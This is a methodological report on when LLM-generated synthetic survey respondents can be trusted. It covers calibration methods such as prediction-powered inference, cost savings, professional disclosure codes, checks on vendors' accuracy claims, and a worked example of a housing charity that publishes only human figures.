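A model can be good for calibration even if it does badly on most of the measures used to judge a synthetic sample on its own. For example, if all its answers are 20 points too high on a scale from 0 to 100, their distribution is badly wrong, but their correlation with the real answers is unaffected and the correction removes the whole 20 points.

Too little variety in the synthetic answers does more damage. On Pew's trade question, 98% of synthetic respondents chose China, but only 42% of real ones did. The correlation between synthetic and real answers could therefore be no higher than 0.12, even if every real person who chose China had a synthetic twin who did too. Calibration would remove the 56-point error, but it would make 500 interviews at most as precise as 507 without it.

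The gain in precision also depends on which model output the researcher uses. Suppose people's profiles explain a quarter of the variance in their answers. If a model gives the average answer for each profile, its output has a correlation of 0.5 with the real answers, and 500 interviews give the precision of 656. A perfect synthetic sample, which draws each answer at random from the true distribution for that profile, has a correlation of only 0.25, and 500 interviews give the precision of 532. For calibration, she should therefore ask the model for probabilities or average several runs for each profile.

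The correlation has to be calculated across people on one question. A correlation that pools many questions will usually be higher, because the model can predict that most people like holidays and few like taxes without predicting how individuals differ. In the European survey by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers had a correlation of 0.40 with individuals' general attitudes to AI, which would make 500 interviews about as informative as 590 without the synthetic answers.

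The noise ceiling also limits the gain. In Park and colleagues' data, even a perfect prediction of everyone's stable opinion would correlate at 0.87 with their actual answers, giving 500 interviews the precision of only about 1,800.

This effective sample size is different from the number of people a synthetic sample could replace on its own. In Pew's experiment, the average error was 12 points, about what a random sample of roughly ten people would give on a typical question.

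### What it saves

Van Loon and Kanopka's *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) uses $5 as an example price for a human response and one cent for a synthetic one. At those prices, 500 interviews and 10,500 synthetic answers cost $2,605. If ρ is 0.5, getting the same precision from people alone would take 656 interviews and cost $3,280, so using synthetic answers saves 21%. The saving falls to 5% if ρ is 0.3, and below about 0.2 the combined sample costs more than interviews alone.

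Detailed profiles and better models make synthetic answers more expensive. At ten cents each, the same design would cost $3,550, more than the 656 interviews it replaces. The company would do better to generate about 2,000 extra answers instead of 10,000, which would save roughly 12% compared with interviews alone if ρ is 0.5.

These savings depend on the company already having profiles of thousands of people it hasn't interviewed, drawn from the same population as the people it has. A firm with a customer database or a standing survey panel may have them. A firm that would first have to interview each person for two hours, as Park and colleagues did for their most accurate twins, could ask the survey question in the same interview instead of predicting the answer.

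Hullman and colleagues also warn that a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's error reliably may have enough to answer her question without the model. In the delivery example with ρ at 0.5, calibration narrows the margin of error from 4.4 points to 3.8. That improvement probably wouldn't matter to a company deciding whether to launch the service, but it might matter to a health agency that needs a precise figure and has a fixed budget.

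### Other ways to combine the two

Design-based supervised learning, by Egami and colleagues, starts from the synthetic average and subtracts the model's average error among the people interviewed. With a simple random sample, this gives the same estimate as PPI with λ = 1, but the researcher can also interview some groups at higher rates, provided she sets the probabilities herself. If she interviews 20% of customers over 70 and 4% of the rest, she counts each older customer's error 5 times and each younger customer's 25 times. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, suggests doing more interviews where the model is least confident, which requires this kind of weighting. Design-based supervised learning also works for regression coefficients, so it can remove the bias that arises when a model's errors are related to a predictor such as income.

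In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply PPI to study planning. They use the term "PPI correlation" for the correlation that determines the gain. From this correlation and the prices of a human participant and a synthetic answer, a researcher can work out which mix of the two gives the best chance of detecting an effect.

Plug-in correction, as Ludwig and colleagues describe it, corrects every synthetic answer before averaging. The researcher uses the interviews to train a second model that predicts the language model's error from a person's profile. If the language model overstates demand by 25 points among city customers and 10 points elsewhere, she subtracts 25 from each city customer's answer and 10 from everyone else's. This could capture patterns that a single average misses, but the result depends on how well the second model learns them. A flexible model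 trained on 500 people may learn noise, so she should correct each person's answer with a model trained on other people.

A simpler version fits a straight line that predicts real answers from synthetic ones, then applies it to the synthetic average. Hullman and colleagues attribute this method to Wang and colleagues (2020). For a mean, it equals the weighted PPI estimate with λ set to the slope of the line.

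### Reported gains

The gains in real studies have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions. At the example prices above, the predictions would have cost about $1,000 and replaced participants who would have cost more than $6,000, so even a small gain can save money in a very large study.

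Krsteski and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller human sample. Gligorić, a co-author, describes a test on a large American diet survey, in which a model generated a day's food for people with given profiles. Adding 10,000 synthetic answers to 100 human ones raised the effective sample size by about 15%, and the estimated average was within 5% of the true one. This gain also implies a correlation of about 0.36 between synthetic and human answers. Individuals' intake was still hard to predict because people with the same profile eat very differently. Among White women in their late sixties who weighed 60 to 70 kilograms and followed no special diet, daily intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories.

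Calibration should help more with simulated raters, because a text contains much of the information that determines its rating. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, and a simulated rater flags 85% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Its correlation with the human labels is then 0.73, and 500 human labels plus 10,000 simulated ones estimate the share of unsafe replies about as precisely as 1,030 human labels would. Calibration doesn't correct individual labels, so a developer who trains a reward model on the simulated labels would still be training it on their errors.

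### Experiments

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends the method to randomised experiments. The treatment effect is the difference between two group averages, so the researcher can correct each average separately and give the model's answers a different weight in each group. Van Loon and Kanopka prove that, under suitable conditions, the estimates are unbiased at any sample size.

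They also use a model's ability to answer as the same person under both conditions, which a participant usually can't do. For each person not interviewed, the researcher takes the difference between the two synthetic answers. People who score high under one condition tend to score high under the other, so much of the variation between people cancels out.

This method makes an estimate more precise when real and synthetic answers are correlated within each condition. A model that doubles the size of an effect, as GPT-4 did in the test by Ashokkumar and colleagues, can still add precision if it predicts which participants will give high answers. A model that predicted every treatment effect perfectly but not how participants differ would add none. GPT-4's high correlation with real effects across experiments therefore doesn't show how much precision it would add.

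Van Loon and Kanopka illustrate their software with a budget of $5,000. That would pay for 1,000 participants, with an expected standard error of 0.060. The same budget could instead pay for 970 participants and synthetic answers under both conditions for 7,500 more people, which lowers the expected standard error to 0.043. Reaching 0.043 with participants alone would take about 1,900 people.

Those figures, however, come from simulated data in which Van Loon and Kanopka generated the synthetic answers from the outcomes themselves, with correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 in the two conditions. If the correlation were about 0.35, as the real studies above imply, the same budget would be worth only about 1,100 participants. The plan is based on a simulated pilot with 200 participants and a true effect of 0.30. The participants alone gave an estimate of 0.50, and the most flexible correction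 gave 0.18. The correction had the smaller standard error, but any single estimate can still be some distance from the true effect.

### Trust, correct or walk away

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, offer companies a procedure for deciding what to do with a synthetic consumer panel. A panel can represent the wrong customers or give the wrong answers for the right customers, and reweighting can fix only the first problem. The procedure has three main checks:

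| Check | Proceed | Caution | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective share of synthetic profiles left after weighting them to match real customers | Above 10% | 1% to 10% | Below 1% |
| Lowest correlation between two models' rankings of customer groups | Above 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.80 | Below 0.50 |
| Slope when predicting real answers from synthetic ones, within each group | 0.5 to 1.5 | Outside that range | Opposite sign |

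The first two checks need no new interviews, so a company can use them to reject a panel cheaply, but they aren't enough to accept one. To choose "trust", the company needs human answers to the question. To choose "correct", it also needs a complete list of the people it invited to its survey, with a record of who answered. The company uses the list to estimate each person's chance of answering, then gives more weight to respondents who resemble the people who didn't reply. It uses the synthetic answers as additional information about everyone on the list.

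Tigre and Souto are inconsistent about the third check. In their table, a slope outside the range is a reason for caution, but in their text it is a reason to walk away, and a slope of 0.48 leads to walking away in their example. They also withdraw a correction from an earlier version of their work because its main term cancelled out algebraically.

They applied the checks to two existing datasets. In the first, Falcon-40B had rated political parties on behalf of ANES respondents. Slopes ranged from −0.004 to 0.274, and the model's ratings of the Democratic Party were 18.7 points too cool for Democrats and 3.0 points too warm for Republicans, so the verdict was "walk away". In the second, GPT-4.1 mini had simulated whether the people in Twin-2K-500 would buy 40 grocery products at given prices. The synthetic purchase rate was 43.1%, against a real rate of 44.1%, and slopes ranged from 0.80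 to 0.93, so the verdict was "trust". For high-income customers, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28, and the verdict changed to "correct".

The order of the checks is sensible, but the pass marks are weak. Tigre and Souto call them operational defaults and did not validate them. The slope doesn't detect a uniform error, so a panel that put every customer's score 20 points too high could have a slope of 1 and pass. A perfect synthetic sample could fail, because its slope would be 0.25 if profiles explained a quarter of the variance. Agreement between models can also be almost meaningless when there are few groups. Three models ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans identically by warmth towards the Democratic Party, but they put Democrats' average rating at 55, 84 and 90, when the real figure was 73. A company should compare the averages in each group as well.

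### When the correction fails

Calibration removes the model's error but not errors in the human sample. The people interviewed have to be a random sample of the target population, or the researcher has to know how likely each person was to be included. In one of Tigre and Souto's simulations, the synthetic answers were right on average but the human respondents weren't typical of the population. PPI++ moved the accurate synthetic estimate towards the inaccurate human one, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 73% of the time.

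To test their correction, Tigre and Souto hid some of the human answers in the two datasets and tried to recover the full average. When the chance of an answer being missing depended only on recorded facts about the person, the estimates were almost exactly right. When it depended on the answer itself, they were off by 5.3 to 5.7 points on the 100-point scale for the parties, and the 95% intervals almost never contained the true average. If customers who dislike a product are less likely to reply to a survey about it, having a list of everyone invited won't correct the resulting error.

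The configuration also has to stay the same for everyone. Suppose the old version of a model overstates demand by 8 points and the new version by 3. If the company measures the error with the old version and generates the remaining answers with the new one, it will subtract 8 points instead of 3, and the estimate will be 5 points too low. The company should also keep the interviewed people's answers to the question out of the prompt and the fine-tuning data. Otherwise the model would predict those people's answers more accurately than anyone else's, and the measured error would be too small.

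Correcting the average for a whole population can make the estimate for a group within it less accurate. Suppose a model overstates support by 10 points among men and understates it by 6 among women. In a population that is half women, the average error is 2 points too high. Subtracting 2 from everyone makes the overall estimate right, but the error for women grows from 6 points to 8. Tigre and Souto cite such a case from Krsteski and colleagues, where correcting the overall average increased the bias for women by 58.5% and reduced it for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7%.

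The researcher therefore has to correct the synthetic answers for each group she reports using human answers from that group. If only 25 of her 500 respondents are over 75, their answers alone have a margin of error of about 20 points. Adding 500 synthetic answers for the same group reduces the margin to about 17 points if the synthetic and human answers have a correlation of 0.5. To get most of the precision she needs for a small group, she still has to interview more of its members.

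For a group with no human respondents, there is nothing to correct with. The average for group g is

E[Y | g] = E[f | g] + E[Y − f | g],

and the last term requires real answers from the group. Borrowing the error from another group means assuming that the model is equally wrong about both. Pew's April survey shows how badly that can go. The synthetic figures for approval of Trump were nearly right for Democrats, so a correction based on Democrats would have changed almost nothing. Among Republicans, it would have left an error of 19 points.

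A correction can also go out of date. Pew's January survey would have given a correction of −9 points for approval of Trump. The synthetic figure hadn't changed by April, so the same correction would have given 37%, but real approval had fallen to 34%.

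## What evidence to require for each use

Professional codes now require researchers to label synthetic answers and describe how they produced them. None of the three codes discussed below sets a minimum accuracy for these answers, so whoever runs or commissions a study has to decide what evidence is enough.

### What the rules require

In AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, research participants are by definition human beings. Digital twins and other synthetic respondents don't count, and anyone who includes them in a study of public opinion has to identify them as the product of AI. Researchers also shouldn't use the words "poll" or "survey" for data that AI created. When they release results, to the public or to a client, they must state:

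- whether AI generated the sample, and if it generated only part of it, that not all participants were human
- how they generated the synthetic responses
- how many human responses they collected from each source
- which tasks AI performed
- at which steps they checked its output, and how
- the limitations of the AI tools

A researcher can comply with the item on checking even if they don't know whether anyone validated the output, as long as they disclose that. Stricter parts of the code forbid fabricating data and implying more confidence than the method justifies. But AAPOR deliberately leaves advice on good methods to separate publications.

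The main such publication is the task force report by Rothschild and colleagues, which first proposed these disclosures. It describes three uses of synthetic respondents, roughly in order of increasing risk: testing a questionnaire before people see it, filling in missing answers or thinly covered groups afterwards, and replacing people altogether. It rates synthetic responses as the riskiest of the core tasks that AI can perform in a survey, and only handing the whole workflow to AI is rated riskier. One reason is that readers can inspect a questionnaire that AI helped to write, but can't tell from a table of synthetic answers whether the process that produced them was sound.

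Rothschild and colleagues recommend judging any use of AI by four criteria: validity (whether the model is doing the intended task), performance (how well it does it), sensitivity (whether small changes to the prompt or model alter the result) and reliability (whether repeating the process gives the same result). They don't set universal thresholds, but they want researchers to choose their own before using the model for real work. They say researchers shouldn't use a model in substantive analyses until it has met the criteria for validity and performance.

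They list further disclosures for studies that others may want to reproduce. These include the model version, the dates of use, the prompts and settings, any fine-tuning data, known biases, and whether earlier answers could influence later ones. They urge journals to require these for publication. Researchers who use a vendor's platform often can't find out such details. If so, they should say what they don't know and why.

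The list leaves out the number of synthetic answers, which Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting because it reveals little about data quality. Their model statement for a synthetic study nevertheless opens with "500 synthetic responses". A reader might well take that for a sample with a margin of error of about four points, so it helps that they go on to explain that synthetic responses can't have one.

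The International Chamber of Commerce and Esomar, a worldwide association of researchers, publish a joint code for market research that more than 60 associations recognise. Under ICC/Esomar (2025), researchers must tell a client when they use synthetic data or synthetic personas, how much human oversight there was, and what biases they know of or suspect. They must also give the client enough technical information to assess the validity of the results. When they publish, they have to disclose synthetic data only if it played "a significant role", which leaves them some room to decide what counts.

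The most useful provision for a buyer may be the one that lets clients ask to arrange independent checks on the quality of data collection and preparation, although it doesn't mention AI. A buyer of synthetic answers could write this into the contract and specify that the checks include a comparison with people's answers.

The Insights Association, the American trade body, requires its members to disclose the model and version, the technique and the source of the data (*Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics*, 2026). Members must also keep AI-generated data clearly distinct from data from people, and regularly evaluate their models for bias. Penalties range from a private warning to public expulsion, but the association can expel only its own members.

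Agencies can also seek certification under ISO 20252, the international standard for market, opinion and social research. Daily Research News Online's *ISO Insight Standard Updated* reported the announcement of a new version on 1 September 2026. According to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252* and the Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard*, the new version adds requirements for AI policies and monitoring and strengthens those on data quality in sampling and panels. Neither source lists a pass mark for synthetic data among the changes. A certificate is evidence that an agency follows documented procedures, not that its synthetic customers answer like real ones.

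More guidance is coming from AAPOR (2026), which has set up a subcommittee to continue the task force's work. ESOMAR's *Codes and Guidelines* offers buyers of AI-based research a checklist of 20 questions. Neither organization is likely to settle on a single accuracy threshold, because the acceptable error depends on the decision.

### Whether any test could justify replacing people

Some objections to synthetic respondents have nothing to do with accuracy. Rothschild and colleagues ask whether a generated answer is a form of public opinion at all, given that nobody expressed it, and they see no consensus on when, if ever, such answers can stand in for human ones. On the strictest view, no accuracy test could answer this objection. Even a perfect election forecast wouldn't be a reason to cancel the vote, and a published poll is somewhat similar because it is presented as a report of what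 people said when asked. Pew's policy of publishing only figures from real people fits this view.

The objection is much weaker for a company that wants to predict how many people will buy a sandwich, because the company doesn't need anyone to have expressed an opinion. The objection therefore affects what researchers may call synthetic answers and whether those answers belong in public polling, but it doesn't settle whether they can be useful.

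Hullman and colleagues object instead to how "validate-then-simulate" generalizes from tested cases to untested ones. The untested case may differ only slightly, such as in the number of rounds in a game, or it may differ greatly. Hullman and colleagues discuss proposals to simulate people from the past, responses to questionnaires too long for anyone to finish, and new versions of the Stanford prison experiment that would be unethical to run. Simulation would often be most valuable in settings where nobody could discover that it was wrong.

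They are more favourable to "simulate-then-validate", in which the researcher uses the model to decide which study to run and then runs it on people. If the model is wrong, she wastes some effort but doesn't publish a false finding. This matches the distinction between exploratory research, which looks for promising hypotheses, and confirmatory research, which tests them. Hullman and colleagues accept unadjusted simulations for much exploratory work but recommend statistical calibration for confirmatory work.

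In the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, GPT-4's predictions were good enough to choose which messages to test but not to replace the test.

Vendors who sell synthetic respondents as a replacement usually have to rely on validate-then-simulate, because their customers want answers to new questions. Suppose a vendor advertises a panel that is "90% accurate". Pew's abortion question shows how little that means until the vendor defines accuracy. The table scores Pew's two synthetic samples, and a dummy sample with a quarter of respondents on each answer, in four ways (figures in per cent):

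| Definition of accuracy | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | Equal quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minus the error in the "legal" total | 98 | 88 | 90 |
| 100 minus the average error per answer | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Wasserstein score, as in Santurkar and colleagues | 92 | 91 | 91 |
| 100 minus total variation | 79 | 80 | 84 |

A vendor could truthfully describe the Opus sample as 79%, 90%, 92% or 98% accurate, depending on the definition of accuracy. Random guessing would score at least 84% under each definition. A vendor could also advertise the average error of 12 points across Pew's whole experiment as "88% accuracy."

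A buyer should ask the vendor how a simple baseline scored on the same questions. She should also ask who chose the questions, whether the human results were public before the model's training ended, how many configurations the vendor tried, and how large the errors were in each group. If the vendor can't answer, the easiest remedy is to give it 20 or 30 questions to which she already has unpublished answers.

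### The circularity objection

People use synthetic respondents to avoid the cost of human data, but they need human data to show that the synthetic answers are accurate. A researcher who asks 1,000 people her question to check the model's answer no longer needs the model.

This objection is very hard to answer for a single question. Calibration weakens it only a little, because the savings in studies so far have been modest.

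The objection is weaker when there are many questions. Suppose a retailer wants to put 400 questions to its customers over the coming year. It lists all 400, draws 60 at random, asks real customers those, and counts how many synthetic shares are off by more than five points. If none are, the retailer can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the 400 would be. If three are, the limit rises to about 12%. Sixty questions fit into one long questionnaire, so the retailer runs one survey instead of the seven or so that 400 questions would need.

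This reasoning is the same as in any opinion poll, except that the retailer samples questions instead of people. It also answers part of the argument by Hullman and colleagues. The retailer can generalize from a random sample of questions to the rest of the list, as Manning and Horton did with their games, whereas agreement on a convenient set of old questions is weak evidence about new ones.

However, this conclusion covers only questions on the list. If a competitor goes bankrupt in June and the retailer wants to know where the competitor's customers will go, the conclusion doesn't cover that question because it wasn't on the list when the test questions were drawn. The retailer could test a few new questions as they arise through the year, but each result applies only to the period when the test was run, since opinion or the model may change afterwards.

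An overall accuracy rate also doesn't show which questions the synthetic sample gets wrong. A retailer making 100 small decisions may accept that five of them rest on bad figures, but a hospital planning one new clinic has no other clinics to offset a mistake. A test of overall shares doesn't check differences between groups either.

So the reply works best for organisations that ask many similar, low-stakes questions of the same population, keep the same configuration throughout, and can tolerate some errors. It works badly for a researcher with one important question, as in most academic studies and public polls.

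### Requirements by use

The seven uses below differ mainly in what happens when the synthetic answers are wrong, and whether anyone would notice.

When a synthetic respondent tests a questionnaire, mistakes usually do little harm, because people will still answer the final version. The model has to follow the instructions and choose options that exist. A researcher can test whether it catches faults by planting some, such as a question that sends people without children to questions about their children's school, and counting how many the synthetic respondents expose. The model isn't a reliable way to find confusing wording. Pew's synthetic respondents knew far more than real people did, so they may easily answer a question that confuses many people.

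To choose among designs, a researcher needs the model to rank them correctly, but doesn't need accurate effect sizes. The researcher can test the ranking on past experiments whose results can't have been in the model's training data, and compare it with experts' rankings. The researcher then has to test the top-ranked designs on people. That test would miss any good design the model wrongly rejected, so it makes sense to include one or two rejected designs chosen at random. If these do as well as the top-ranked designs, the model isn't helping.

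Filling in missing answers is harder to check because the true answers are unknown. Rothschild and colleagues suggest looking for implausible answers, such as a 65-year-old woman who takes birth control pills, and comparing the results with those of conventional statistical methods for missing data. The researcher can also hide some of the answers people gave and see how well the model recovers them. This test assumes that people who skipped a question resemble those who answered it. If people with high incomes are more likely to skip the income question, the model may recover the hidden answers well and still underestimate the missing incomes.

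Population shares need the strongest evidence if anyone will publish them or base a large decision on them. The model must pass an equivalence test on questions newer than its training data, and be more accurate than an old survey or whatever other estimate is easy to get. Because these tests use other questions, passing them supports only a rough internal estimate. For a published figure, the reasonable minimum is a random human sample on the question itself, with calibration if it improves precision enough to justify the extra work.

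Each difference between groups that the researcher plans to report needs the same tests, along with a check on how much answers vary within each group. These are needed even when the overall result is good.

The circularity objection is strongest for groups that surveys rarely reach. Hullman and colleagues cite researchers who hope to use simulations to study elites and small minorities because real members are hard to recruit. But Rothschild and colleagues expect synthetic answers to be less accurate for exactly the groups that cost most to interview. If no real members take part, a researcher can't test or correct the synthetic answers. She can still use the model to prepare a questionnaire for the group or to decide which subgroups to recruit more heavily.

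Labels used to train a chatbot affect a product and not just a report, so the developer has to test the chatbot as well as the labels. Rothschild and colleagues advise against relying only on language models to evaluate other models' work. They wrote this as general advice for survey research, but it applies here too.

The italicized requirements in the table come from the professional codes, Rothschild and colleagues, or Hullman and colleagues. The others are inferences from the evidence on how synthetic answers fail.

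| Use | Tests to pass | Human benchmark or other comparison | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretesting a questionnaire | *Follows routing and answer options*; exposes planted faults | List of planted faults; a few real people for the wording | *Usually nothing* |
| Choosing among designs | Ranks past designs well across several configurations; *people test the chosen design* | Unpublished or newer experiments; experts' rankings | Number of designs screened and number tested on people |
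| Filling in missing answers | *Plausible, consistent answers*; recovers hidden answers; preserves spread and correlations | Real answers hidden from the model; *conventional imputation* | *That AI filled in answers, and how anyone checked them*; share of answers filled in |
| Population shares | *Pass mark set in advance*; equivalence on new questions; stability; *calibration for confirmatory claims* | Random sample with the same wording; last survey | *How the answers were generated, number of people, checks made*; pass mark and all results |
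| Group differences | Correct gap and correct spread within every group reported | Enough people in each group | *As for shares*; number of people and error in each group |
| Hard-to-reach groups | As for group differences, using members of the group itself | Specially recruited members | *Gaps in coverage*; whether any members took part |
| Training labels for AI | Agreement with raters; distribution of ratings in each group; blind comparison of the trained chatbots | New human ratings of new replies | Model version; share of simulated labels; who the human raters were |

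For every row in which synthetic answers contribute to a result, the researcher should record the configuration, repeat the tests when it changes, and look for signs of memorisation if any of the human results were public before the model's training ended.

The professional codes cover research but not chatbot training, so all the disclosures in the last row are inferences. These disclosures matter because a developer who later downloads a set of preference labels has no other way to tell whether a person chose the labels.

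### A worked example: a housing charity

A charity wants the government to limit rent increases. It plans to publish the share of renters who support a limit, compare renters under 30 with older ones, find the best of twelve campaign messages, and describe the views of renters who arrived in the country within the past two years. It can afford to interview 1,200 people from a national register of tenants. A vendor offers it digital twins of another 20,000 people on the register.

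The charity starts with the questionnaire. It plants eight faults in a test version, and the synthetic respondents expose seven, so it uses synthetic respondents to check the real version too. It also tries the questions on 20 renters. Five of them take "limit on rent increases" to mean that rents can't rise at all, so the charity rewrites the question. None of the synthetic respondents had misread it this way.

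To help choose messages, the charity has unpublished results from ten earlier campaigns, each of which tested twelve messages on people. In seven of the ten, the simulation's top four included the message that did best with people. Picking four messages at random would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. The charity's staff managed six out of ten, so the simulation isn't clearly better than they are, but it is a reasonable second opinion. The charity chooses three messages that both the staff and the simulation ranked highly, and adds one at random from the rest. Each message will go to 300 of the renters the charity interviews, after they have answered the main question. With groups of that size, the charity can expect to detect a difference of about 11 points between two messages, but probably not a smaller one.

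Before the interviews, the charity decides that it will use the synthetic share only if it is within four points of the human one. It draws 1,200 tenants from the register at random (assume that all of them answer). The results are as follows:

| Quantity | Human | Synthetic | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among all renters | 61% | 74% | Publish the human figure |
| Support among renters under 30 | 67% | 90% | Publish the human figure |
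| Support among older renters | 58% | 66% | Publish the human figure |
| Gap between the age groups | 9 points | 24 points | Publish the human figure |

The synthetic share is 13 points too high, with a 90% interval of about 11 to 15, so it fails by a wide margin. In the human data, the 95% interval for the gap between the age groups is wide, at about 3 to 15 points, but 24 points is still well outside it.

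Calibration would remove the 13-point error. If real and synthetic answers have a correlation of 0.3 across people, it would also reduce the margin of error on the overall share from 2.8 points to 2.6. The charity decides not to calibrate because it would have to explain the method to journalists, and the 0.2-point reduction would not persuade any politician.

Only 30 of the 1,200 renters arrived recently, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points for their views. The vendor offers to simulate 500 more. The charity has no good way to check them, since a comparison with 30 real people could miss even a large error, and the synthetic answers have already failed for renters in general. It spends the vendor's fee on interviews in other languages instead. To reduce the margin to six points, it will need about 270 recent arrivals in total, and it will have to report the shortfall if it can't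 find that many.

The published report gives the number of people interviewed and the margin of error, and it mentions that a model helped reduce twelve messages to four. None of its figures on public opinion come from synthetic respondents. If the charity had skipped the interviews and published the vendor's 74%, correctly labelled as AI-generated, it could have met every disclosure requirement in AAPOR's code with a figure that was wrong by 13 points.
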